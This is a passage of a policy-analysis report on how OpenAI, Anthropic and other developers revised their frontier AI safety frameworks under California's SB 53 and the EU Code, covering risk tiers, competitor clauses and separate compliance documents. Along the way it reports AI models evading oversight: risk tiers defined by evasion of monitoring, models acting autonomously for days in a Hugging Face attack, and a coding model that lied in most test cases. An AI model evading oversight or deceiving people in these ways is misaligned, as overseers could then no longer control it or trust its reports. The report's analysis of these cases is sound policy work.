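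However, the new category has no tiers. OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It made much the same argument for dropping persuasion in 2025. Without tiers, a model can't trigger safeguards by becoming more manipulative. In the formula, q is zero, as it would be if OpenAI had left the category out.

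OpenAI has published no tier for manipulation, which may breach the EU Code's rule on further tiers. The AI Office could ask for one. The omission probably doesn't matter in California.

OpenAI also restored nuclear and radiological threats to its weapons category, but only in name. The second tier covers biological and chemical threats, and the examples in the third are biological. OpenAI repeats its explanation about classified information and promises further research. This may satisfy SB 53, which requires only a description.

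OpenAI wrote more about loss of control than it had in 2025. A model reaches the second tier if it can match a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by researchers who monitor its written reasoning. At the third tier, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. The Preparedness Framework has no comparable levels for evasion. The new tiers are the best evidence that a legal list can lead a developer to define levels where it previously had none. However, OpenAI describes them as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and it does not assign specific safeguards to each tier.

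### Where removals happened

The table compares the risks on the two legal lists with what OpenAI and Anthropic cover in each of their documents.

| Risk | On California's list | On the EU Code's list | OpenAI, voluntary (April 2025) | OpenAI, compliance (May 2026) | Anthropic, voluntary (July 2026) | Anthropic, compliance (as described in July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Thresholds | Tiers | Thresholds | Covered |
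| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Research only | Named, no tiers of their own | No threshold | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Thresholds | Tiers | No threshold | Covered |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Thresholds for self-improvement only | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Thresholds for sabotage and automated research | Covered |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | Dropped | Named, no tiers | No threshold | Covered |

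Of the removed categories, nuclear, radiological and cyber risks are on both lists, and manipulation is on one. The removals are therefore not concentrated among harms that no law covers, which is where they should be concentrated if the laws had simply pushed companies towards the gaps in the lists. Companies made the removals in documents that were voluntary at the time, while both companies' compliance frameworks cover every risk on the two lists, at least by name.

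That pattern suggests that legal mandates limit the removal of risk categories, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic's compliance framework is a year old and OpenAI's is about six months old, so neither company has had much time to remove categories. Both companies also wrote their frameworks to cover both EU and California rules. A developer subject only to California's rules could omit manipulation, and might also omit help to human hackers, since SB 53 counts cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight.

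The removals give the incentive view only modest support, because none clearly involved both a threshold that models were close to reaching and expensive safeguards. Safeguards for persuasion may have been expensive, but models were probably not close to the threshold. Neither condition obviously held for nuclear weapons, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold to avoid. The no-effect view, which holds that companies drop categories they have come to consider less dangerous, explains the nuclear removals well but not the cyber removal.

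SB 53's list gives no protection against harms that its drafters didn't foresee. In 2023 OpenAI promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. Thezvi noticed that its 2025 framework lacked this explicit promise, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for such risks. If a new risk emerges, a company can avoid setting thresholds for it by never adding it as a category, and a comparison of the company's old and new frameworks would show no removal.

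## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival is careless, without raising a threshold or dropping a risk category. Such clauses have existed since the first safety frameworks, before laws made the frameworks binding.

### Early exceptions for reckless rivals

A week after Anthropic published its first policy, METR, then called ARC Evals, warned in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that such policies could fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, if careful developers slowed down and careless ones did not. It therefore suggested letting a developer exceed its own limits if the developer believed that rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted other ways of preventing this, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

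METR's proposal would have required a developer using the exception to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. A company that tells the government this gives it a reason to stop the work, so the exception would have been a poor way to disguise a response to ordinary commercial pressure. Karnofsky helped METR with the proposal's framing and language.

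Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by Williams and Freund, had a narrower exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it.

In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" measures. For example, the exception could then have applied if a respectable competitor released a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, with weaker filters than Anthropic required. The 2023 wording would not have covered this case, because it would not have been an extreme emergency. Anthropic promised that in such a case it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.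 METR had wanted developers to try this before using the exception, but Anthropic could do it afterwards.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in the same area, provided that it:

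- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment;
- assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had made an announcement, and they could partly test the last condition by trying the same tricks on both companies' products. The condition about overall risk is much harder to check, and a careless rival makes it easier to meet.

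Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attempts to get help with a pathogen and a rival's stop 20%. Anyone OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that letting its own figure fall to 60% would barely change the overall risk. Its filters would still be far better than the rival's, but they would let through eight times as many attempts as before.

This argument has some force for misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. It is weaker for loss of control, where each poorly controlled model adds to the danger. In a hypothetical case where a rival's model has a 3% chance of escaping control and OpenAI's has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is about 4%. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own model also has a 3% chance, that rises to about 5.9%. The same calculation applies to any independent risks. OpenAI's clause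 covers self-improvement on the same terms as biology and cybersecurity.

The framework also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The four conditions do not apply to this routine assessment. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards for a new model because similar models were already available, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a model, but it may summarise or redact them, so readers might not learn how much the comparison mattered.

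### Anthropic starts from the lower level

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The promise had always been conditional, but the exceptions, which applied if rivals were careless, appeared only in a footnote. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was firm.

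Version 3.0 removed the commitment. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse are in the first group, but the strongest safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry.

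An appendix to the policy sets out when rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. It covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
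- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but it will not necessarily delay.

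"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so models below that threshold trigger only the third commitment.

Anthropic used to start from the higher level of protection and could go down if rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower level and goes up if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. For a highly capable model, the two approaches compare as follows:

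| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Policy of October 2024 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Full safeguards | Strong argument that risk is contained, with delay if needed |
| All have strong safeguards | Full safeguards | At least as much protection as rivals, with delay if needed |
| One has weak safeguards | Full safeguards, unless Anthropic decides to lower them | Anthropic's own plan |
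| It can't tell | Full safeguards | Anthropic's own plan |

The last row may matter most, because companies keep much of their security and testing secret. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often not have enough information to tell whether a situation applies. When it doesn't know what rivals are doing, the new policy applies the weaker requirement, whereas the old policy kept the stronger one.

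This became a practical question in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. Suppose OpenAI is a few months behind, and Anthropic can't establish how well OpenAI controls its models. Anthropic then doesn't have clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that all its rivals are careful, so neither commitment to delay applies.

Anthropic can still choose to delay, and in April it added to the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" for safety in other cases. It has also kept some of the openness that METR wanted. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models already make the world dangerous, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how this affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit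 Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more commitments that apply regardless of what rivals do, such as setting a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet the unilateral commitments it did make.

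### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances. The careful developer also loses influence on policy and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, keeping a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do could leave the world less safe.

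The usual reply is that competitor clauses let the least careful developer set the standard. A single careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors has the same weakness, since it applies only if all competitors are careful. If four developers have comparable models, three have clauses like OpenAI's, and the fourth releases its model with almost no safeguards, the other three can all consider relaxing theirs. OpenAI's fourth condition would keep them from lowering their safeguards to the careless developer's level, but they could go almost that low if they judged that the overall risk had barely changed.

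The defence also justifies staying at the frontier only if the company is safer than those that would overtake it, which every developer has an interest in believing about itself. A company could use its lead to test and share new safeguards, but the clauses don't require it to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Anthropic comes closest to such a requirement, because it must explain in its reports why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

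Pausing might also help solve the collective problem. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would be a credible sign that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could push others to act. They doubt that the company would have the same effect by admitting an unacceptable risk in a report and going ahead anyway. They also wrote in March that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should have been putting more effort into regulation.

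That last criticism is now somewhat weaker. Anthropic proposed legislation in June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made further proposals on the pace of development. OpenAI followed within hours, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI wants common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards when a model was about to pass a set level of capability. It argues that developers could then take precautions without falling behind those that took fewer. A company that wanted rivals only as an excuse would have little reason to ask for rules that would remove that excuse. But until a proposal becomes law, supporting it commits a company to little, and OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this one.

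### Thresholds that compare a model with others

A threshold can also be defined so that whether a model reaches it depends on rivals. Meta's 2025 framework, one of the twelve listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, bases its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. On a literal reading, a second model with the same dangerous ability would not reach the threshold if the first was already available, so its developer would not need a competitor clause.

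This kind of test gives developers a reason not to release first. If two companies have finished equally dangerous models, the first to release has to apply the safeguards, and the other can then argue that its own model adds nothing unique. In the earlier formula, q, the chance that a model reaches the threshold, falls each time a rival releases a comparable model.

Other developers avoid this by comparing a model with the tools available in a fixed year. OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021. For its current novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines don't change when competitors release dangerous models. The developer may still relax its safeguards because of those models, but it has to admit that its own model crossed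 the threshold.

Relative tests are sensible when anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, because keeping a new model from giving it then protects nobody. This argument is most convincing when the existing model is open-weight, since public weights can't be recalled. A rival that offers its model only as an online service can improve its filters or withdraw the model next week, and a company that weakened its own safeguards to match would no longer have a reason for doing so.

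The EU Code sets security requirements by comparison with open-weight models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) follows this approach. It requires strong protection of a model's weights only if the model is at least as capable as every open-weight model, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve. A company that had no part in setting this duty frees developers of less capable models from it by publishing a powerful open-weight model.

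The Code also has lighter rules for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In METR's example, a developer with such a model need not give independent evaluators access to it and can skip the full reassessment otherwise due every six months. These rules are less open to abuse than a competitor clause because the reference model's own risks must count as acceptable, so a rival's reckless release should not qualify. A developer could still gain by choosing a convenient reference model or by understating how much more capable its new model is.

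### What a regulator could still challenge

A competitor clause protects a developer under SB 53 only if it is in the compliance framework. If the developer promises a safeguard in that framework without exceptions, a clause in a separate voluntary policy does not excuse removing the safeguard. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals is in an appendix to its voluntary policy, so California could not use SB 53 to penalise the company merely for breaking that promise.

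Suppose a developer copies OpenAI's clause word for word into its compliance framework. When its model reaches the biology threshold, the developer installs the promised filters. A rival then releases a similar model with poor filters, and the developer announces that it is loosening its own. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework, and the framework permits this. Because the developer hasn't changed the text, it may not have to publish the justification required for material modifications.

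The Attorney General could still make several arguments. The first is that the developer did not meet its own conditions. A failure to make an announcement would be simple to prove. If independent tests found the developer's filters worse than the rival's, the state would have a strong case that the developer had broken the requirement to stay more protective. The requirement for rigorous confirmation is more debatable, though the state could ask what evidence the developer had on the day it acted. To challenge the claim that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, the state would need its own estimate of how many attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model.

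The state could also argue that the announcement was a materially false statement about compliance, which SB 53 penalises. If someone used the weakened model in an attack, the state could sue under unfair competition and public nuisance law, as it did against OpenAI in November.

Most of these arguments depend on how precisely the developer wrote the clause. OpenAI's conditions are valuable to a regulator because the regulator can show that a company broke them. If the clause said only that the developer "may take the safeguards of other developers into account", the first argument would largely no longer apply. A company that wanted to limit its legal exposure would therefore choose the vaguer wording.

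The clause would be a weaker defence in the EU, because the AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks permit. In METR's example framework, a developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. The AI Office could accept that a rival's release had changed the risk and still conclude that the developer's reduced safeguards were inadequate.

The earlier illustrative figures show when such a clause is worth having. Suppose that once a model reaches the threshold, there is a 60% chance that a rival's conduct lets the developer use the clause, and that doing so costs $20 million in criticism and paperwork. Suppose also that rewriting the framework would cost $300 million and that regulators accept the clause:

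- With no law, the clause cuts the expected cost of a strict threshold from $100 million to $46 million, a saving of $54 million.
- With a 30% chance of California's $1 million fine, the saving is almost the same.
- With a 30% chance of the EU's fine of up to $600 million, the clause cuts the cost from $150 million to $66 million, a saving of $84 million.

If rewriting the framework costs only $50 million, the clause saves $9 million in every case, because the developer could cheaply rewrite the framework instead. Legal penalties therefore make competitor clauses more attractive mainly where the fines are large and changing the framework is expensive. But the largest fines are in Europe, where a regulator also has the most power to reject the clause.

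### Use of the clauses so far

In July 2026 Anthropic repeated in its policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". Its commitments to delay could have applied only after its November announcement about automated research. The company has since postponed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, but it is unclear from this whether rivals' conduct played a part. The policy allows Anthropic to pause for other reasons, so the delay alone is not evidence that it was following the appendix.

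OpenAI's public decisions in 2026 have mostly gone in the opposite direction from its clause. In August it was applying tougher safeguards to the later stages of training, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It later suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says it chose to do this despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

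That uncertainty would also make the clause hard to use properly, since OpenAI would first have to confirm that a rival's safeguards were worse. Companies struggle to compare even their models' abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that different developers' scores on perplexity, a basic measure of how well a model predicts text, are hard to compare. A developer that followed OpenAI's conditions strictly might rarely be able to relax its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group's routine assessment has no such requirement, and OpenAI could use it to accept weaker safeguards because of rivals without announcing the decision.

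## Separate compliance documents and looser wording

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the promises in its compliance framework, but the developer decides which document that is. A company with a demanding voluntary policy can leave that policy unchanged and write a second document that promises less to serve as its compliance framework. If one of its models then reaches a threshold in the voluntary policy and the promised safeguards are missing, California can't use SB 53 to penalise the company for breaking that promise.

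Loose wording can give a developer much the same protection within a single document. The state can more easily show that a developer's filters missed a stated target than that they weren't "appropriate". In the earlier formula, separate documents and loose wording both lower e, the chance of a penalty, without changing q, the chance that a model reaches the threshold, so comparing thresholds alone would miss them.

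### Anthropic's two documents

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. But on 19 December 2025 it published a new document for complying with the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of using that policy. Anthropic was the first major company to detail how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic considered best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

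The compliance framework covers more risk categories than the voluntary policy but seems to promise less in each. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards at each one. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter frameworks, so it has reason to read the document harshly, but Anthropic's own summary is consistent with the criticism. Anthropic says the framework explains its "approach to mitigations", which is all SB 53 requires.

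At the time, Anthropic's voluntary policy still committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. If the company had released a model in January 2026 that reached the old CBRN-4 threshold, without the security that threshold required, it would have broken that policy. But if Gallagher's description is right, it could still have complied with SB 53, as long as it assessed the model and handled the risk in the general way its compliance framework described.

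### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 came into force. OpenAI writes that it meets "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. The two documents can be compared clause by clause:

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) |
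|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower threshold | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | The same |
| Biology, upper threshold | Enabling experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or making a threat without human help | The same |
| Cyber, lower threshold | Removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Nearly the same, but framed as help to "small organizations" |
| Cyber, upper threshold | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same |
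| Duty at the lower threshold | Specified standards for security and for safeguards against misuse | "Appropriate" measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level |
| Duty at the upper threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | No separate duty |
| Models used only inside the company | Covers AI agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk of evading oversight |
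| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

OpenAI barely changed the biology and cyber thresholds, but it removed most of what depended on them. For example, a model can reach the upper cyber threshold in the compliance framework without triggering any particular safeguard. Under the incentive view, this pattern would be the clearest sign of a response to the law. It also shows that a developer can reduce its legal exposure without setting its thresholds high.

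One threshold did become harder to reach. In the voluntary policy, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The compliance framework covers self-improvement under loss of control, where the top tier also requires a model to be stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out evasion. A model that sped up research that much but lacked the stealth would be Critical under the voluntary policy and below the top tier of the compliance framework. However, SB 53 lists loss of control and not faster research, so OpenAI may simply have followed the statute's categories.

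The compliance framework does contain one firm promise about release, that OpenAI will not deploy a model without further measures if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so the state would probably have to show that the company had judged a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. Promises about procedure are easier to enforce. OpenAI commits to test models before release and document why it considers the risk acceptable, and the Attorney General could ask for those records. The Midas Project's September complaint about missing risk levels concerned a procedural promise.

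OpenAI may have had reasons other than legal exposure for keeping the wording general. In Europe, the same document serves as the public summary of a safety framework written for the EU Code, and summaries leave out detail. In California, however, the document is the framework. The Attorney General could argue that the voluntary document counts too, because OpenAI says the two "together describe" its practices. That argument would be difficult to make because OpenAI explicitly designated only one of them.

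Lawyers also had ordinary reasons to recommend a new document. ZwillGen, a law firm, advised large developers that they would need to compile their policies into a single framework and might have to make existing ones more specific to satisfy SB 53. OpenAI's new document is more specific about how a model might evade control but less specific about the safeguards tied to cyber and biology thresholds.

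Anthropic and OpenAI are only two of the companies the law was written for. It is unclear which documents Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft rely on in California, so the split can't yet be called an industry practice.

### Disputes over what a promise covers

A company can also limit a promise after publishing it, by interpreting it narrowly. Gallagher describes two such cases.

Google's framework calls for new risk tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model still applied. It later said that it had run additional tests and that they confirmed the update was safe. Google could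 argue that a score on reasoning puzzles is not "material" to the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the quoted wording does not settle whether it is.

In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the MASK test. A week earlier, the company had ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on that test. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A precise limit is of little use if the developer can decide afterwards which models it covers. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so the law can't have been the reason for xAI's decision.

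### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's February 2026 allegation was potentially the first test of SB 53. It concerned one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each row gives a capability threshold, the associated risk and the required safeguards. For High capability in cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards column lists no other condition.

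The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, does mention long-range autonomy, meaning sustained action without human direction. A model that could get past OpenAI's technical controls might, "in conjunction with" that autonomy, undermine the company's handling of every other risk. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without claiming to have the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, calls the company's own wording ambiguous and says it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

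The text gives OpenAI some support. If a High rating in cybersecurity were enough by itself, the framework's separate rule on misalignment reports for models with long-range autonomy would add little in cybersecurity, although it would still matter in biology. But a reader who wants to know what OpenAI requires will look in the column that lists its requirements. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

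Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to determine whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and concluded that it had no evidence of the capability. It had applied the opposite burden of proof to cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it might have had to install the misalignment safeguards.

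Cost could explain the difference. OpenAI had safeguards against cyber misuse ready for release, but its monitoring of models used inside the company reviewed their actions only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this would have been inadequate for the report its framework describes. The company was thus cautious where it had safeguards but demanded evidence where it lacked them, as a developer avoiding expensive safeguards would. One model is weak evidence, though, and OpenAI says its internal experts also judged that the model lacked the autonomy.

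The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action under SB 53 over this release is known. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company was preparing another version, but no published rewording of the disputed row is known.

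The Midas Project's allegation relied on the Preparedness Framework being OpenAI's framework under SB 53. In May, however, OpenAI designated a separate compliance framework, which has nearly the same threshold but does not require misalignment safeguards when a model reaches it. If OpenAI released a similar model today, critics could make the same complaint about the voluntary Preparedness Framework, but they would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken the law.

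### The same wording after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 revived the dispute. OpenAI's models had operated on their own for days, so the company could no longer easily argue that its latest models lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

Several experts also thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which the Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Johnston agreed, on a plain reading, but saw a possible loophole. One route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe flaws, which give an attacker control of a computer's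 operating system. The other route requires a new attack strategy against a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the definition, but said it would publish a technical report after its review.

The compliance framework defines its top cyber tier in almost the same words, so OpenAI could have had the same argument about it. But the promise to halt was in the Preparedness Framework, which was by then voluntary, and the compliance framework did not require OpenAI to halt anything when a model crossed its top tier. Before the attack, OpenAI had written that it "expect[ed]" to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. It classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September, and no new version is known to have appeared by then. This did not breach even the voluntary policy, because OpenAI had not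 promised an update.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 still covers some of what a voluntary policy says, even if a developer moves a promise there from its framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, how the developer manages that risk, and whether it complies with its framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that such statements carry the same maximum penalty as breaking the framework.

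The ban applies differently to facts and promises. If a developer's voluntary policy says the company monitors all internal use of its models, and it doesn't, the claim is false wherever it appears. If the policy says the company will monitor all internal use by next year, and the company later changes its mind, the statement was not necessarily false when the company made it. A cautious lawyer would therefore suggest writing a voluntary policy as a list of goals and recommendations.

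One objection to the ban is that it discourages companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. If an employee tells an interviewer that the next model might help someone build a weapon, the company may later have to defend that statement. Employees therefore have a reason to decline to answer, and over time the public could hear less from the people who know most about the risks.

SB 53 limits this effect in two ways. It requires large developers to publish certain documents, so they can't stay silent altogether. It also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should protect a researcher whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong. But nobody has to write a blog post or give an interview, and a company may prefer silence to proving that its statement was reasonable.

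Defenders of the ban can also reply that companies already had commercial reasons to avoid the subject, and that other laws already punished misleading claims. California is suing OpenAI under one of those laws. This suggests that the ban does little more to discourage companies from speaking, though a small new risk can still sway someone who was undecided. The ban also gives readers more reason to believe a developer's statements, because the developer could be fined for making them up.

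Developers have kept making awkward disclosures since the ban took effect. OpenAI volunteered that its framework was ambiguous and its internal monitoring was not good enough for a safeguards report. The ban may have encouraged this, because claiming full compliance without mentioning these problems would have been risky. But these disclosures can't show how much companies have left unpublished.

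### Audits of a developer's own text

Many critics of SB 53 want independent audits, which Illinois will require from 2028. An auditor could find breaches that outsiders can't see. But if the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, the developer has an incentive to make vague promises.

Suppose one developer promises that its filters will stop 95% of test requests for help with a biological weapon, and an auditor finds that they stop 93%. A second developer promises "appropriate" filters, and the auditor finds that they stop 60%. The first developer fails its audit and the second can pass, although the first has far better safeguards. Before its next audit, the first developer can improve its filters or delete the number from its promise, and deleting it is cheaper. In the formula, an audit raises e a lot for a precise promise but very little for a vague one.

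Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework for this reason. ARI argues that SB 53 would not even stop a developer from declaring that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. An auditor could only confirm that the developer had done what it declared.

An auditor who also judged whether the safeguards were adequate would remove much of this advantage, but would need a standard to judge them by. Gallagher suggests copying financial reporting. In the United States, a specialist nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, so companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against. Under a related proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the government would choose the outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

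Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, considers SB 53's lack of prescribed standards a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. A standard written in 2024 might have barely covered AI agents that work for days without supervision, and a developer could have met it while neglecting their risks. Large companies might also influence a standard to suit themselves. In August, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, one expert told Fortune (2026) that the change could also hinder its competitors.

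Auditors could reduce the reward for vagueness without any technical standard by listing the promises that were too vague to test and declining to give an opinion on them. In the second developer's case, the auditor would report that the promise of "appropriate" filters could not be checked. Customers and legislators would then no longer mistake the report for a pass, although this would not make the filters any better.

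Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, pointed out that OpenAI published its compliance framework the day after the Illinois House passed the audit bill, but acknowledged that the timing might be a coincidence. A company could hardly write such a document in a day, and OpenAI needed one for California and Europe anyway.

### The case for keeping two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both present the split as a way to go beyond the law. If every promise in a policy carried a penalty, a company would include only those it was sure to keep. With a separate compliance framework, it can meet a stable legal minimum and still publish goals that it may miss. The Massachusetts law on pollution plans likewise let plants set goals that they might miss.

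Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance document also has practical advantages. SB 53 defines catastrophe by a number of casualties and covers models above a fixed amount of computing power, while OpenAI wants its voluntary policy to use its own definition and to apply regardless of computing power. The freedom to revise the voluntary policy is a weaker reason to separate them. If Anthropic had designated its Responsible Scaling Policy under SB 53, it would have had to justify each material change publicly, but it already publishes a changelog with its reasons.

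If this explanation is right, voluntary policies should become more ambitious once the legal duty applies to a separate document. Anthropic's record is mixed. Two months after separating the documents, it dropped its commitment to pause, but it also introduced regular Risk Reports, some with external review, and a public list of safety goals. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will adopt both the reports and the list.

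In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition intensified. It was referring to transparency practices, which the law protects. Anthropic's commitment to pause was in its voluntary policy, where SB 53 did not protect it, so fear of a penalty under SB 53 is a poor explanation for why the company later dropped it.

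## Whether the laws caused the revisions

Developers loosened parts of their safety frameworks in the same two years that California and the EU made such frameworks legally required. The laws may have caused this, but developers could also have been responding to competition, to what they had learned about the risks, or to models about to reach a threshold. The order of events rules out some of these explanations, and companies the laws don't cover provide a partial comparison.

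### The revisions and the legal dates

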